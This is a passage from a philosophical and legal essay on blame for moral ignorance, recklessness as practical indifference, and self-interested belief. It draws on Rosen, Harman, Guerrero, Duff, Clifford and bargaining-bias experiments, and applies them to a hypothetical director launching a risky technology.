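In an example from Rosen's *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999), Ed strays onto private land while walking in the woods. He is to blame for his ignorance, and therefore for trespassing, if he carelessly overlooked the signs, but not if he looked out for signs and still missed them. He could have checked the property records at the municipal office, but walkers have no duty to be that careful.

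Michael Zimmerman and Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, extend this reasoning to moral ignorance. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person is to blame for a wrong she does in ignorance only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not reading a warning.
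3. She is to blame for that earlier failure only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. If she didn't know, one has to look for a still earlier failure.
4. The first three steps apply to ignorance of morality as well as ignorance of facts.

The search can end only when it reaches something she did while believing she shouldn't. Philosophers call this akrasia.

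For example, a surgeon orders type A blood for a patient with type B because she forgets to double-check the chart. She is not thinking about the chart, so she does not knowingly do wrong at that moment. If she knew that she tended to forget and that she ought to ask a colleague to remind her, but didn't bother, she is to blame for not asking. If the lapse was out of character, the argument implies that she is blameless.

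The fourth step is the most controversial. Rosen defends it with the example of Smith, an American father in 1952 who saves for his sons' college education but not his daughters'. Everyone he takes seriously thinks this is normal. Smith treats his daughters unfairly, but Rosen thinks it unreasonable to blame him, because he would have had to invent a new sensibility for himself to see his mistake. If he later sees the mistake, he should apologise and make amends.

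The director is more like Rosen's version of President Truman. Suppose that bombing Hiroshima was wrong, but that Truman ordered it after reviewing the moral considerations on both sides as carefully as so grave a decision required. In Rosen's view, Truman did something wrong, perhaps monumentally wrong, but was not morally responsible for it. To blame the director, a critic would have to find an occasion on which she knowingly did wrong in forming her moral view. For example, she might have cancelled a meeting with her opponents because she feared they would persuade her, though she knew she owed them a hearing. If she had listened to all of them and remained unconvinced, she would have an excuse under Rosen's argument.

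It would also excuse much less sympathetic people. Rosen imagines a woman, Bonnie, who elbows a parent with two whining children into the gutter and takes their taxi. She knows she has no right to it, but she doesn't think their rights and welfare matter much. Rosen describes this as ignorance of how much weight moral reasons deserve, the kind of mistake the director's critics accuse her of making. In his example, a virus rewired Bonnie's brain and caused her indifference. Rosen suggests that the ordinary causes of bad character may be no more our fault than the virus was Bonnie's, but he admits that this part of his case is tendentious.

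According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think an argument with such consequences must have gone wrong somewhere. The argument still has defenders. In a 2022 book, reviewed by Robichaud (2025) in *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman continues to hold the "pretty radical" view that all blame originates in knowing wrongdoing.

### When the moral belief is itself the fault

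One reply rejects the third step. The philosopher William FitzPatrick gives the example of Mr Potter, a businessman who considers his ruthless practices merely aggressive. FitzPatrick thinks Potter is to blame if arrogance, laziness or dogmatism kept him from taking other views seriously, even if he never noticed these vices in himself. Neil Levy answers that we cannot reasonably expect Potter to correct his outlook when he sees nothing wrong with it.

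In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Harman (2011) objects to both Rosen and FitzPatrick. She thinks FitzPatrick is too optimistic about what careful thought achieves, because people can consider a moral question seriously and still get it badly wrong. In her version of the case, the businessman worries when his brother calls him ruthless. He discusses the criticism at length with his brother and others, and concludes that economic progress always has casualties. He has neglected no duty to inquire, but Harman still thinks he is to blame for his actions and his belief. She holds that we are morally obliged to believe the moral truths relevant to what we do.

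Harman also denies that innocent mistakes of fact support Rosen's fourth step. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, blamelessly believing it is sugar. Rosen would say Anne is innocent because she doesn't know she is doing wrong, but Harman says it is because nothing Anne knows or believes could make her blameworthy. Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning Bill, or even that she might be. A slaveholder who thinks slavery is permissible still knows that he is enslaving people, and Harman thinks that knowledge is enough to make him blameworthy. Similarly, the director knows that she is exposing everyone to a 2% risk of death.

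Harman suggests that such people may be blameworthy because they do not care enough about what actually matters. A case in Bjornsson's *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism* fits this suggestion. Vera knows that a vase may be behind a museum door, but she thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it because the museum shouldn't put fragile objects there. She has the facts right, and her opinion about what she is entitled to do seems to be part of what is wrong with her. Rosen and Zimmerman's argument, however, implies that she is to blame only if she knowingly took an unjustifiable risk of reaching the wrong moral conclusion.

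Harman's account is more convincing about Vera than about the director. Vera cares too little about other people's property and has nothing important to weigh against it. The director may care a great deal about both the people who would die in a catastrophe and the sick people her cures would save, but weigh their interests wrongly. A slight error would be weak evidence that she cares too little about anyone. But if she would accept a 50% risk of mass death for a better painkiller, her weighing would show contempt for the people she endangers, however long she had thought about it.

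### People who learned the wrong values

Harman's view is harsh on people raised with bad values. She imagines a man from a Mafia family who believes he owes loyalty only to his own and kills a shopkeeper for refusing to pay protection money. She also imagines a member of a tribe in conflict with its neighbours who has never heard of any other morality and kills a rival to assert his group's dominance. Harman says both are blameworthy, and calls their situation "constitutive moral bad luck" because their circumstances made them morally bad in some respects.

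Neither man chose his upbringing, which raises the question of how he could have known better. Rosen says of an ancient Sumerian slaveholder that only "a moral genius" could have seen that slavery was wrong when everyone around him accepted it. Others doubt that it was so hard to see. According to Harman, the philosopher Michelle Moody-Adams points out that people who benefit from a practice may not want to see what is wrong with it.

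Mason (2015) offers a compromise by distinguishing two kinds of blameworthiness. The ordinary kind applies only to people who act against their own moral knowledge. The objective kind applies to morally ignorant people whose ignorance shows bad will, though unfortunate circumstances in their formative years can undermine it. On this view, the tribesman's upbringing might count in his favour, but Vera's opinion of museums would not count in hers.

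The director could make only limited use of this defence. She may have spent her career among people who treat a 2% risk of catastrophe as normal, but her critics publish their objections and she can read them. If she has considered those objections carefully, her position is closer to Truman's than to the tribesman's.

### Husak on blame and punishment

The legal philosopher Douglas Husak argues in *Ignorance of Law* (2016) that criminal law should take moral ignorance much more seriously and that ignorance of the law should usually be a complete excuse. He assumes that criminal law should conform to morality and that courts should treat mistakes of law like mistakes of fact. On his account, a person deserves blame for responding badly to the moral reasons she has, and she cannot respond to reasons she does not believe exist.

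Suppose two directors launch identical systems. One thinks the launch is wrong but wants the money, and the other thinks it is right. Husak holds that someone who knows she is doing wrong is more blameworthy than someone who does the same thing without knowing it is wrong. If punishment should match blame, the second director should receive a lighter sentence, or perhaps none.

A judge could take some of this into account at sentencing. Husak (2022), in *Ignorance of Wrongdoing and Mens Rea*, explores a bolder change, under which a defendant who did not know that her conduct was wrong would lack the mental element of the offence. Prosecutors would have to prove that the director knew the launch was wrong as well as that she knew about the risk, so the sincere director would not be guilty. Husak expects most theorists to resist the idea, and admits that its implications "should give us pause".

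His comparison works well for the two directors but less well for the man in Duff's example who attacks a driver for taking his parking place. An attacker who knows he is doing wrong at least recognises that the driver has a right not to be hit. One who sincerely thinks a parking place justifies a beating doesn't recognise even that, and it is far from obvious that he deserves a lighter sentence. Sincerity seems to reduce blame more when a decent person might hold the same mistaken belief.

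*Excusing Mistakes of Law* also rejects Husak's symmetry. It argues that the law does and should excuse some mistakes of law, but is right to excuse them less readily than mistakes of fact. On this view, a sincere moral mistake could justify some leniency without justifying an acquittal.

Blame can also be partial when a person is at fault for her ignorance. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard who skips ten minutes of her training to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important, and misses the instructions for resuscitating infants. She later performs the wrong kind of resuscitation on a baby, who dies. On the moderate view, she is to blame, but less than a lifeguard who knew the right procedure and didn't use it. Similarly, if the director missed her ethics board's briefing because she was busy, she might be partly to blame for a moral mistake that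 the briefing would have corrected.

### The director who is only 70% sure

So far the director has been certain that the trade is acceptable. Suppose instead that she is 70% confident of this, and thinks there is a 30% chance that launching would be terribly wrong. She still puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, so her doubt is entirely about values.

Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, argues that acting despite such a doubt can be a fault in itself. In Guerrero's example, Douglas wants to kill a pig for dinner. After careful thought, he cannot decide whether pigs have a moral status that would make this wrong. He has plenty of other food that he would enjoy and knows is permissible, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame for killing the pig when he knew he did not know whether it was wrong, even though he is not to blame for his ignorance,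 since the question is hard and he made a reasonable effort to answer it. This contradicts the first step of Rosen and Zimmerman's argument.

Harman makes a similar point about uncertainty over facts. Alice thinks the white powder in her spoon is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide, and stirs it into Bob's coffee. Whether she is to blame for being unsure doesn't matter, because she should not have served him the coffee while unsure. According to Harman, Rosen suggested he could accept this because Alice knows it is wrong to take a 50% risk of poisoning someone. By the same reasoning, the doubtful director may know she should not take a 30% chance of doing something terrible when she could wait.

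Guerrero's main principle concerns killing a living thing whose moral status is uncertain, but nobody doubts that the director's potential victims matter. Her decision is more like the one in a related principle he also finds plausible, which concerns invading another territory without knowing whether the invasion will do more harm than good.

Guerrero's principles make an exception for people who believe that something of substantial moral significance compels them to act. The director could cite the patients her cures would save. But Guerrero means that she must think she has a decisive moral reason to launch, and she can hardly think that if she sees a 30% chance that launching is wrong. A director who was certain might think so, but Guerrero would also require her to have formed the belief with enough care. The care required depends on the stakes. Someone counting a town's residents may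 only need to knock at an abandoned house and shout through the door, while someone about to demolish it may have to search every room, perhaps twice.

Guerrero also considers expressing the doubt in numbers, although he thinks people seldom have precise enough figures. Suppose launching is worth 100 units of moral value if the trade is acceptable and −1,000 if it isn't. For the doubtful director, the expected value of launching is (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 1,000), or −230. For the certain director, it is 100. If waiting is worth 0, launching has the higher expected value only for someone who is more than about 91% sure that the trade is acceptable.

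But waiting may not be a safe choice. Harman notes that an uncertain person may not be blameworthy if she has no option that she is sure is permissible. Douglas had such an option, because he could have eaten something else. If the director thinks that withholding the cures might also be a terrible wrong, she has doubts about both options, and the 30% figure alone doesn't show that she should wait.

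It is troubling that the doubtful director should be judged more harshly than the certain one. She may have doubts because she took her critics seriously, while the certain director may never have wondered whether she was wrong. Guerrero's requirement of care answers part of this objection, because a director who became certain by ignoring her critics would be to blame for her certainty. But a director who honestly became certain after careful thought would still be judged less harshly than one who thought just as carefully and kept her doubts.

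Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, objects to letting moral doubts determine what a person should do. If they did, she argues, someone certain of a false moral view would be doing what she should by following it, so the false view would excuse her. Harman thinks a person should do what is in fact morally required even if she suspects it might be deeply wrong. On her view, both directors can be blameworthy if the trade is unacceptable, because both knowingly imposed the risk. For Guerrero, the doubtful director could be to blame even if the trade was acceptable, just as a driver who runs a stop light without knowing whether the way is clear is at fault even if the junction is deserted.

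Guerrero's principle also seems to make people blameworthy for ignoring eccentric doubts. Someone who seriously wonders whether trees have moral status would be to blame for choosing a paper bag when a plastic one was available. Guerrero accepts this, because a person who treats something carelessly while thinking it might matter morally is ignoring moral reasons she believes she may have. The director's doubt is easier to take seriously than the doubt about trees, since many thoughtful people share it.

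Both directors are wrong about how much danger the benefits justify, and both may be to blame for that if their weighing shows too little concern for the people they endanger. The doubtful director is more blameworthy because she also suspected that she was wrong and launched anyway, but the other director's certainty doesn't excuse the mistake they share.

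## Duff's account of recklessness as practical indifference

Harman suggests that people with bad values are to blame because they care too little about what matters. Duff builds a similar idea into recklessness itself. On his account, a person is reckless if her action displays a seriously culpable indifference to the people or property it endangers. Duff does not measure indifference by what a person feels, so the director could count as indifferent even though she cares a great deal about the people she could kill.

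### Choice and attitude

Suppose a man burns down his warehouse for the insurance money, certain that the night watchman inside will die. He would prefer the building to be empty, but he is fully responsible for the death. Duff distinguishes two explanations for this responsibility. One is that the man chose the death, because he lit the fire knowing it was up to him whether the watchman lived. The other is his attitude toward the watchman's life, which he was willing to sacrifice for the money.

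The two explanations differ over people who are not certain that they will cause harm. Subjectivists think a reckless person must know about the risk, because they base recklessness on choice. Duff bases it on attitude, so he thinks someone could also be reckless about a danger she never noticed, provided she missed it because she didn't care.

Subjectivists want to keep attitudes out of criminal law because, they argue, people control their choices but not their feelings. If two men each set fire to an occupied hotel, one may feel terrible about the guests and the other may feel nothing, but a subjectivist asks only whether each man knowingly endangered them. Duff agrees that the law should not punish feelings, but he denies that indifference has to be a feeling.

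### Indifference without a feeling

Duff begins with knowledge. Lord Diplock had complained in *Caldwell* that the older test of awareness required a "meticulous analysis" of the thoughts that passed through a defendant's mind. Duff replies that knowledge need not be a conscious thought, because it shows in what people do and in what surprises them. To find out whether an arsonist knew he was endangering life, we could imagine asking him whether he realised that he might kill someone. He knew if his honest answer would have been "of course", but not if it would have been "good heavens".

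The law does not punish a person for intending a crime until he acts on the intention, and Duff treats indifference in the same way. If Ian is unmoved when he hears that Pat is ill, his indifference is not a matter for the law. But if he does something that he knows may injure Pat, and her safety makes no difference to how he does it, his indifference is part of what he does, and Duff calls it practical indifference.

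So distress does not prove concern. A landlord might lie awake worrying that the wiring in his flats will kill a tenant, and still keep renting them out without calling an electrician. Despite his worry, his tenants' safety has no effect on how he runs the building.

### The robber and the bridegroom

In the Scottish case of *Miller and Denovan*, two young men committed a violent robbery, and Miller killed their victim by hitting him on the head with a piece of wood. Miller was guilty of murder under a rule that covers robbers who use serious and reckless violence without considering what it may do. He may have been so intent on the robbery that he never realised the blow could kill. If so, a subjectivist would have to say that he was not reckless about the man's life. Duff thinks he was, because he could hardly have overlooked such an obvious danger unless the man's life meant nothing to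 him. Duff thinks that anyone who can strike such a blow without noticing that it might kill shows indifference in the act itself, so he does not have to guess at a hidden feeling behind it.

Duff's other example is a bridegroom who misses his wedding because he is in the pub with friends and forgets about it. If fault depended on awareness, he would be less at fault than a man who stayed in the pub knowing he was missing his wedding. Duff thinks the bride would be right to reject that distinction, because the bridegroom could not have forgotten if he had cared about her at all.

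People sometimes forget what they care about, however. A devoted mother who has worked two shifts in a row may forget to collect her son from school. Duff accepts that a sudden emergency could explain the bridegroom's lapse, and that a distracted parent might miss a child's sudden illness without being reckless. But he thinks that failing to notice an obvious illness for days could reveal indifference.

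Duff therefore suggests that jurors ask whether anything other than indifference could explain why someone who acted as the defendant did missed the risk. Faulkner, a sailor, went into his ship's spirit room to steal rum, lit a match to see what he was doing, and started a fire that destroyed the ship. He would have recognised the danger if he had thought about it for a moment. Duff considers him grossly negligent but not reckless, because he may have been absorbed in the theft. The fire also threatened Faulkner's own life, which makes it easier to believe that he overlooked the danger for some reason other than indifference.

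The connection between the danger and what the person is trying to do also matters. Miller meant to injure his victim seriously, and death is close to serious injury, whereas Faulkner only meant to steal rum. Duff similarly compares two drivers who speed towards a pedestrian, each hoping that he will jump clear. One is in a hurry, and the other wants to frighten him by putting his life at risk. If both kill, Duff would convict only the second of murder, because the purpose of her driving was to threaten the man's life. The director is more like the driver in a hurry, because the danger is no part of what she wants. So even if her launch were reckless, she would not be a murderer on Duff's reasoning.

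### Beliefs that it is proper to act on

Duff thinks the court wrongly decided *Morgan*, which made even an unreasonable belief in consent a defence to rape. He argues that a man who intended consensual sex would have cared about the woman's consent as much as about his own gratification, and would not have dismissed her plain refusal because of what her husband said. In Duff's view, a man who did dismiss it was reckless about her consent, however firmly he believed she had consented.

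For Duff, a belief is reasonable only if the evidence makes it plausible and it was proper for the person to form and act on it, given what he meant to do. Suppose a patient's truthful sister says that he wants an operation. A friend who hears this may reasonably believe it, but a surgeon with the same evidence has to ask the patient, because the surgeon is about to operate on him. Similarly, Duff thinks that a man's belief in a woman's consent should rest on what she herself has expressed.

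This standard would matter most if the director claimed that the public accepts the risk. Suppose her investors tell her that most people would take a 2% chance of catastrophe in return for new cures. A journalist might reasonably believe them, but the director is about to impose the risk. If people are protesting outside her office and she explains the protests away because of what her investors say, she makes much the same mistake as the men in *Morgan*. Her estimate of the risk is different, because asking the people she endangers would not tell her how likely a technical failure is. That estimate would be improper, in Duff's sense, if she accepted it on weak evidence because their safety mattered little to her.

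### The roofer

Duff's account also treats some people as less culpable than the usual definition does. He imagines throwing debris off a roof he is repairing and hitting someone, having known that a person might be passing below but thought it unlikely. The usual definition would make him reckless because he knowingly took an unreasonable risk. But Duff finds it harsh to convict the roofer of the same offence as a man who expected to hit someone. He calls the roofer "consciously negligent" because the roofer does not display an utter disregard for other people's safety.

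The roofer who throws down debris thinks harm is unlikely, and the danger is incidental to an innocent job. If he threw the debris to frighten a neighbour who might be below, the danger would be part of his purpose. Duff is less lenient towards a man who has sex with a woman believing that she probably consents but realising that she may not. He argues that her consent should be essential to what the man is trying to do, so the man cannot treat it as an incidental matter on which he was a little careless.

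The example is less persuasive if the roofer could have looked over the edge. Someone who won't take two seconds to check whether anyone is below seems to care very little about hitting them, even if the street is usually empty. Duff's leniency is easier to accept if the roofer had taped off the area and put up a warning sign, and a passer-by ducked under the tape.

Duff says that people display indifference most clearly when they knowingly create a risk, but the roofer knowingly creates one and is not indifferent enough to be reckless. For Duff, then, knowledge of an unreasonable risk is strong but not conclusive evidence of recklessness.

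How little a person must care to be reckless is less clear. Stark (2011), in *Culpable Carelessness*, points out that most theories of "indifference" are about people who do not care enough, and that perhaps only Duff means people who do not care at all. Duff says that a robber like Miller "cared nothing" for his victim's life, but he also describes the fault as an "unreasonable" lack of concern. Hardly anyone who took real precautions could be reckless if recklessness required caring nothing. If it requires only caring too little, a jury has to decide how much concern the danger called for.

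### Whether anyone can be indifferent to an unnoticed risk

Williams objects that nobody can be indifferent to something he doesn't know about. One could answer that the defendant would have gone ahead even if he had known, but Williams thinks this makes indifference "too hypothetical" to be a satisfactory test.

The legal scholar Jeremy Horder uses this kind of hypothetical to explain gross negligence. Stark illustrates it with the gas company Transco, which failed to maintain the supply to a house where an explosion killed a family. Stark imagines that the company had skipped checks to protect its profits. If its managers would have changed their policy once told of the danger, they were only "weakly" indifferent. If they would have carried on, they were "strongly" indifferent, which Horder considers the more serious fault.

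Duff's test depends on why the defendant actually missed the risk, not on what he would have done had he noticed it. Duff answers the objection by arguing that what people notice depends partly on what they care about. The bridegroom forgot his wedding because it meant little to him, whatever he would have done if a friend had reminded him.

Williams also recalls that many years earlier, while preoccupied, he flung open his car door on a quiet road without looking. Nothing happened, but he says that he would have blamed himself bitterly if he had injured a cyclist. He insists that he was not reckless, and Duff could agree, since he accepts that a driver may have a momentary lapse of attention without being indifferent. But a driver who never gives cyclists a thought would open the door in the same way. Jurors would have to tell the two apart from the circumstances and from what each driver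 said, which is harder than it was with Miller.

Williams and Duff would often reach the same verdict for different reasons. Duff had earlier described someone who means to injure a person seriously but is blind to the possibility of killing him. Williams replies in *Recklessness Redefined* (1981) with the example of a terrorist who shoots a victim in the knee and leaves him without medical help. If the terrorist said he had not realised that this was dangerous, Williams as a juror would refuse to believe him. Duff would convict him even if the jury did believe him. Duff himself expects that his test will seldom give a different result from the usual one.

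Williams did accept one of Duff's distinctions, between dangers that are integral to an angry act and dangers that are only coincidental to it. A man who assaults someone in a rage may be too angry to see that he could kill him, and that danger is integral to the assault. A driver who jumps out of his car to shout at another motorist may be too angry to notice a passing cyclist, but that danger is coincidental to the shouting. Williams used this distinction to propose that anger should not excuse a person who directs it at whoever, or whatever, he harms.

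### Duff's revised account

Duff (2019), in *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, returned to the problem using the German distinction between accepting a possible harm and trusting that it will not happen. In a passage Greenberg quotes, he describes a reckless person as one who "endorses" a risk as worth taking for the sake of what she is doing. A merely negligent person does not notice the risk, and is pained when she realises she took it.

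The revised account deals more clearly with people like the roofer. Duff gives the example of Beryl, who thinks that the harm she risks probably won't happen and hopes that it won't. The usual definition groups her with people who go ahead without caring whether the harm happens. Duff suggests that "advertent negligence" might be a better name for her fault, since she is not utterly reckless.

Duff still thinks that someone like Miller can endorse a risk he has not noticed. Greenberg argues that this makes no sense, because endorsing a risk is a way of responding to the fact that it exists, and nobody can respond to a fact they are unaware of. A man who stops hammering because the doorbell rings is not responding to the risk that he might smash through his neighbour's wall. Greenberg accepts that a violent attacker's failure to notice the danger may show that he cares too little about other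 people's lives, but caring too little about lives in general is different from accepting a particular risk to one of them.

That objection to "endorsement" seems right, but the earlier language of indifference avoids it, because a person can be indifferent to another's life without having any particular risk in mind. Greenberg objects that the earlier version does not separate recklessness from negligence. Duff says that a reckless person is indifferent to a particular risk or to the interests it threatens, while a negligent person merely fails to pay attention. But Greenberg doubts that failing to pay attention is any better than indifference when a life is at stake and the person is perfectly able to pay attention.

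Greenberg thinks that awareness matters because it gives a person an extra opportunity to hold back. He describes a building foreman who knows that his site's practices endanger the workers but reluctantly continues with them to finish on time. The foreman doesn't want anyone to be hurt, but his reluctance doesn't change the fact that he recognised a reason to stop and went on.

### The director who agonised

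Suppose the director lost sleep over her 2% estimate for a year and spent a third of her laboratory's budget on safety. Then she launched the system, and it killed people. The dispute about unnoticed risks does not affect her case, because she knew about the danger. Jurors applying Duff's test would have to decide whether she was indifferent to it.

Her lawyers would compare her to the roofer and to Beryl. She thought a catastrophe was very unlikely and hoped it would not happen. It was not part of her purpose, and it would have ruined everything she was working for. She also treated the possible deaths as a strong reason against launching, which is why she spent so much to prevent them. Duff notes in his later article that a sufficiently indifferent person might not count the harm as a reason against acting at all. Her lawyers would therefore argue that her fault is at most advertent negligence.

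The prosecution would answer that her sleepless nights were feelings, which cannot acquit her if a man's coldness cannot convict him. The roofer risked injuring one person, whereas she risked mass death, which reasonably calls for far more concern. The prosecution could also point out that "the benefits outweigh the risks" is close to Duff's later definition of recklessness. By saying that the risk was worth taking for her cures, she has said that she endorsed it.

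What she did when safety conflicted with launching would be better evidence than her anguish or her budget. For example, she might have investigated the risks by hiring outside evaluators, letting them choose what to test, and reading their report before she set a date. Or she might have ordered only the tests she expected the system to pass. She could truthfully say in either case that she had the system tested, but only in the first would she have been looking for a reason not to launch.

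Her precautions need similar scrutiny. Filters that stop a system from insulting its users reduce complaints as well as harm, and a laboratory might pay for them even if it cared only about sales. A precaution is better evidence of her concern if it requires her to give up something she wants. If she turned down the six months of work that would have cut her risk to 0.2% because she didn't want a competitor to launch first, her choice would be hard to see as anything but indifference, even if she had already spent a billion dollars on safeguards.

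Jurors could also ask what would have made her stop. If she had cancelled an earlier system when its estimated risk reached 4%, and lost customers as a result, that would be good evidence that the danger could change what she did. But if her estimate for the new system rose from 1% to 2% during testing, and she responded to each increase by forecasting larger benefits, the danger had stopped affecting her decision, even if she sincerely believed every forecast.

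Her reasons for launching also matter. On Horder's account, as Stark explains it, a strongly indifferent person is moved only by values that matter to him, such as his own profit, and not by values everyone has reason to respect, such as other people's lives. The director knew of the danger and went ahead, as strongly indifferent managers would have done. But if she did it for patients, she was weighing some people's lives against others'. Suppose a safer laboratory had offered to produce the same cures at the same time. She was probably acting for the patients if she would have let it, but if she would still have launched to be first, she was endangering everyone for something that mattered mainly to her.

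The director would have a better case if she launched to stop a more dangerous rival. Duff makes an exception for people who risk a harm to avert that same harm, as when surgeons attempt a desperate operation to save a patient's life. A director trying to prevent a catastrophe would be in a similar position, if that was really why she launched. A director who launched to get new cures would not, because she would be endangering healthy people to help the sick.

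None of this evidence is conclusive, and jurors might use it to judge the director's personality instead of her launch. In a 1988 case that Duff mentions, a German court had to decide whether a man who knew he had HIV accepted the risk of infecting partners he did not warn. The court allowed judges to consider his character and past life as evidence of his attitude. Such evidence could end up deciding a case. A director with a record of generous donations might seem too kind to be reckless, although her donations would be weak evidence of how she decided to launch.

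Suppose, though, that all the evidence is in her favour. She looked for reasons to stop, accepted costly delays and had cancelled a system before, but she misjudged how much danger the cures could justify. A jury that thought a 2% risk plainly unreasonable would have to find her reckless under *R v G*. Under Duff's account, the jury could find her guilty of advertent negligence instead. That verdict might describe her attitude more accurately, but it would put a person who knowingly risked everyone's lives in the same category as a roofer who dropped a tile on someone.

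## Optimism shaped by self-interest

A director who has cancelled one system and accepted costly delays may still have a personal reason to believe that the next one is safe. Suppose she owns shares that will be worth a billion dollars if she launches and very little if she doesn't. She might honestly estimate the risk at 2%, when she would have estimated it at 6% if she owned no shares. Her estimate would then be a motivated belief, which she holds sincerely but partly because it suits her.

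Self-interest could produce that difference without any single large error. The director's 2% comes from multiplying a starting risk of 10% by a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. A disinterested person with the same evidence might have put those figures at 15% and 40%, which would make the risk 6%. Neither of the director's figures looks absurd beside the other person's.

### Clifford's shipowner

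The mathematician W. K. Clifford described a motivated belief in his essay *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. People have suggested to him that she may not be seaworthy, which makes him unhappy because an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that she has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect her builders. He is sincerely confident by the time she sails, and he collects the insurance when she sinks in mid-ocean.

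Clifford considers the shipowner guilty of the deaths. He accepts that the man was sincere, but thinks sincerity is no defence here, since the evidence gave the shipowner "no right to believe" that the ship was safe (quoted in The Marginalian, 2017). In Clifford's view, the shipowner's fault was to acquire the belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. If the ship had arrived safely, he would have been just as guilty, though "not found out". By the end he may have been unable to think otherwise, but Clifford still holds him responsible because he knowingly worked himself into that state.

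The shipowner's financial interest explains why he believed his ship was safe, but he was wrong to believe it because his evidence was poor. An owner with nothing to gain would have had no more right to rely on the same evidence. If a thorough survey had found the hull sound, even an owner who badly wanted that result could have believed it with a clear conscience.

One might object that the shipowner's real wrong was sending the ship, whatever he believed. Even a man who was certain of his ship could have had her inspected because so many lives depended on her. Clifford agrees that such a man would have a duty to do so, but adds that someone who has already made up his mind cannot investigate fairly. The objection is closer to how courts reason, since they try people for what they do, and the emigrants died because he sent the ship.

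### Lying, looking away and persuading oneself

By the time the ship sails, Clifford's shipowner no longer suspects that the hull is rotten, so he is neither lying nor wilfully blind. He would be lying, and would have no sincere belief to plead, if he told the passengers that the hull was sound while expecting it to break up. He would be wilfully blind if he suspected that the hull was rotten and sent the surveyor away so that he could later say he never knew.

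Criminal law often treats wilful blindness as knowledge. Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, the United States Supreme Court also required deliberate steps to avoid finding out. A company had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check its own fryer for patent problems without telling him it was a copy.

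The doctrine of wilful blindness matters most when an offence requires knowledge, such as handling stolen goods. A prosecutor seldom needs it to prove recklessness, because a shipowner who suspects that a hull is rotten is already aware of a risk. Sending the surveyor away is useful evidence that the owner suspected it.

Defendants with motivated beliefs are harder to convict. The Code's exception for someone who "actually believes" the fact does not exist would protect Clifford's shipowner from a charge that required knowledge. He would not be reckless under *R v G* either if he no longer saw any danger when he sent the ship, even though he had seen it earlier. An English prosecutor would have to rely on gross negligence manslaughter. Under the Code, how a defendant formed her belief matters to the choice-of-evils defence but not to the definition of recklessness.

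The director admits to a 2% risk, so she has not persuaded herself that there is no danger. Self-interest could have hidden only the risk above 2% from her, and she would be at most negligent about that part.

### The same file, different sides

People can lean towards a convenient belief without noticing any doubts to suppress. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, tested this with a dispute over a road accident. As the economist David Autor describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One took the motorcyclist's side and the other took the driver's. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what a neutral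 person would consider a fair settlement. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a sum, and delay cost both of them money.

Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their sides from the start more often failed to settle. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to interpret evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later.

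Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students in 49 pairs the same case, in which the judge had awarded $30,560. In 26 pairs, the student on the motorcyclist's side expected the judge to award $21,783 more, on average, than the student on the driver's side did. Nine of these pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the students first wrote down the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle.

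The students could earn money or marks for an accurate guess, so they probably believed their biased guesses. Writing down the weaknesses gave them no new facts, which suggests that they had read about those weaknesses and given them too little weight. Some may instead have taken the exercise as a hint about what the researchers wanted. In earlier work by members of the same group, warning people about the bias made no difference. The participants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

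The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their side first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful.

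In Spamann's (2024) study of a mock Supreme Court argument, over half of the law students who had to argue for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those on the other side. Asking them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect. The gap was wider when the students received their sides 30 minutes before the argument rather than five days before, which counts against the theory that bias comes mainly from reading the evidence with a side in mind. If Spamann's result holds more generally, the director could not protect her safety team's judgement just by letting them study a system before she gave them shares in it.

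### Beliefs that make selfishness look fair

Besides wanting to win, as the students did, a person may want to believe that the people she takes from deserve it. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, studied this with a variation on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide something with another. In their version, the recipient could take a side payment for accepting a smaller total, rather like an official who takes a bribe at the public's expense.

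Some dictators could take more of the recipient's tokens than others. Those who could take more did, and were also more likely to believe that the recipient had accepted the side payment. This was true even when there was a prize for accuracy. A dictator who claimed to believe this only to give the experimenters an excuse would have risked losing the prize, so at least some of these beliefs were probably sincere.

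The director's belief about her rival could serve the same purpose. If the rival is careless and certain to build anyway, she can see her own launch as a public service and the billion dollars as incidental. The dictators were guessing about strangers, so they could easily settle on a convenient answer. She has more evidence than they did, but she could still reach a convenient conclusion more easily about the rival's intentions than about a failed safety test.

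### Bankers who bought houses

The prizes offered in experiments are small compared with the price of a house. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied how people who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into investments, bought and sold their own homes before the financial crisis. House prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. If these people had known a crash was coming, they should have sold their homes or at least stopped buying.

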